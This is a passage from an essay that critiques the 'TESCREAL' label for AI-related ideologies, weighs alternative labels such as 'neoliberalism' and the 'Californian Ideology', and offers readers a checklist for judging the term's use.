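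Defenders of the bundle can answer that Chinese companies copied a goal that TESCREALists had already set. This is plausible, since DeepMind and OpenAI showed everyone else what was possible. There were also a few direct contacts, such as the cosmist Hugo de Garis, who ran an artificial-brain laboratory at Xiamen University until 2010. But if companies with no interest in the ideologies will pursue AGI once someone has shown that it may work, the ideologies can explain why the race started but not why it continues.

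### The split between accelerationists and safety advocates

Torres can explain the split over AGI as a quarrel between believers in the same religion, or a "clash of eschatologies". But Torres could also have explained agreement, citing a shared faith in utopia if everyone in the bundle had backed AGI, or a shared fear of apocalypse if everyone had opposed it. The split is evidence for Torres's explanation only if that explanation made a split more likely than rival explanations did.

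Financial interest explains part of the split, because Andreessen invests in young AI companies and safety rules could cost them money. But financial interest doesn't explain why Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused AI companies of recklessness.

Disagreement about how dangerous AI is explains the split between Andreessen and AI safety advocates better than the label does, whether or not the two sides hope for the same distant future. Brennan told Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many safety advocates expect it either to kill everyone or to make us immortal. Brennan probably exaggerates the gap, because Andreessen's manifesto predicts an "intelligence takeoff", but the two sides do disagree about the danger.

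They also disagree about who matters. Effective accelerationists declared on an early website that they had "no affinity for biological humans". Brennan, by contrast, called Yudkowsky "one of the most profoundly anti-death people I have ever met". Torres thinks both positions lead to human extinction, Yudkowsky's because he would welcome posthumans. But a policymaker could not learn from the word "TESCREAL" which of them would accept the deaths of people now alive.

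All these explanations concern the companies. None of them, including Gebru and Torres's, explains why an epidemiologist worries about an engineered virus.

### Other critics' labels

"Neoliberalism" is a comparable label, although critics did not invent it. Some liberal economists used the word for their own ideas from the late 1930s, and Milton Friedman put it in the title of a 1951 essay. By the 1990s it was almost entirely a term of criticism. The political scientists Taylor Boas and Jordan Gans-Morse examined 148 journal articles published between 1990 and 2004 and found that scholars rarely defined it and almost never used it for anything they approved of.

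Scholars did good work with the word "neoliberal" when they tied it to something they could investigate. Historians studied the Mont Pelerin Society, which Friedrich Hayek started in 1947 and which left membership lists and meeting records. Economists could examine particular policies, such as selling state industries or removing trade controls. When writers used the word for anything to do with markets, readers learned mainly that the writer disapproved.

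Historians could write the same kind of history for parts of the TESCREAL bundle, using the Extropians' email archive, the grants, the conference programmes and the early papers on existential risk. Gebru and Torres have done their most useful work in this area.

Another critics' label, the "Californian Ideology", has lasted for thirty years. Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron used it in the 1990s for the mixture of countercultural ideals, free-market politics and faith in technology that they saw in Silicon Valley. Boucher and McAvan treat TESCREAL as its latest form. The older label makes a smaller claim, because it describes the general outlook of a place and an industry and doesn't require deciding whether a particular researcher holds the ideology.

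*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) proposes a third label, for the belief that technology drives social change and solves problems better than anything else can. The definition doesn't include longtermism, which can be used to support the doctrine, by arguing that humanity's future requires AGI, or to oppose it, by arguing that AGI might end that future. This label covers Andreessen but not a researcher who wants AGI stopped, whereas "TESCREAL" can cover both.

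Scholars of religion have suggested an even narrower label. The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) quotes Torres on the "secular religion" of AI, a phrase that doesn't require listing seven movements. A contributor to the same forum proposes the term "AI secular religion" for the habit of expecting miracles from the technology.

### Naming one idea at a time

Critics of longtermism can call it "longtermism". Its supporters use the word and have published a definition, so a critic can show which premise fails. Thorstad did this for its arithmetic, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* does it for the claims about AI. A longtermist can answer either argument, but has no similar way to answer the charge of belonging to the TESCREAL bundle.

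In *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) studied what members of one movement do. They point out that critics have widely attacked effective altruism's philosophy but seldom studied its philanthropy. They found that claims to scientific and technical expertise were central to how effective altruists justified their giving to tropical diseases, lab-grown meat and AI safety. A critic who began with posthuman utopias might never have looked at the work on tropical diseases.

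Roytburg and Miller likewise describe the origins of AI safety research without the acronym. They mention Bostrom and Yudkowsky, a 2016 paper that turned the two men's worries into five technical problems, such as how to stop a system from exploiting flaws in its reward, and the later influence of effective altruism. Their account is short, but readers can use it as a starting point for further research.

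Narrower words have drawbacks too, since a writer who discusses only longtermism will miss the link between the Extropians' email list and the founding of OpenAI. A name for the whole group helps in telling that history, provided the writer doesn't also use it to describe each member.

*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) suggests how critics could keep their objection without condemning the whole field. It separates the general concept of AI safety, which nearly everyone can accept, from particular conceptions of it, which differ over what AI is for and its place in human history. The ideas that critics call TESCREAL make up one conception. Critics who reject it can propose an alternative and debate which is better founded, rather than whether the researchers are morally impure.

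### What to do on meeting the word

A reader who comes across "TESCREAL" in an article can work out fairly quickly what it tells them.

1. Find out who is meant. It may be a person, a company, a donation or a whole field. If it is a field, check whether the examples are all founders and billionaires.
2. Replace the word with one of the seven tenets and see whether the sentence is still true. If no single tenet fits, the writer may mean only that the person has connections to the movements.
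3. Look at the evidence. A person's own statement is the strongest, and membership of an organisation is weaker. A shared funder, colleague or footnote shows very little about belief.

A DAIR heading refers to the Future of Life Institute's "$665 million TESCREAL donation". "TESCREAL" could describe the donor, the institute or the purpose of the gift. The donor, Vitalik Buterin, a creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, has also funded research on reversing ageing, which is some evidence that he is a transhumanist. The news report that DAIR links to describes the institute as pushing for strict safety rules on AI, which is not a tenet of any of the seven movements. The heading provides no evidence about the beliefs of the scientists whose research the institute later funds.
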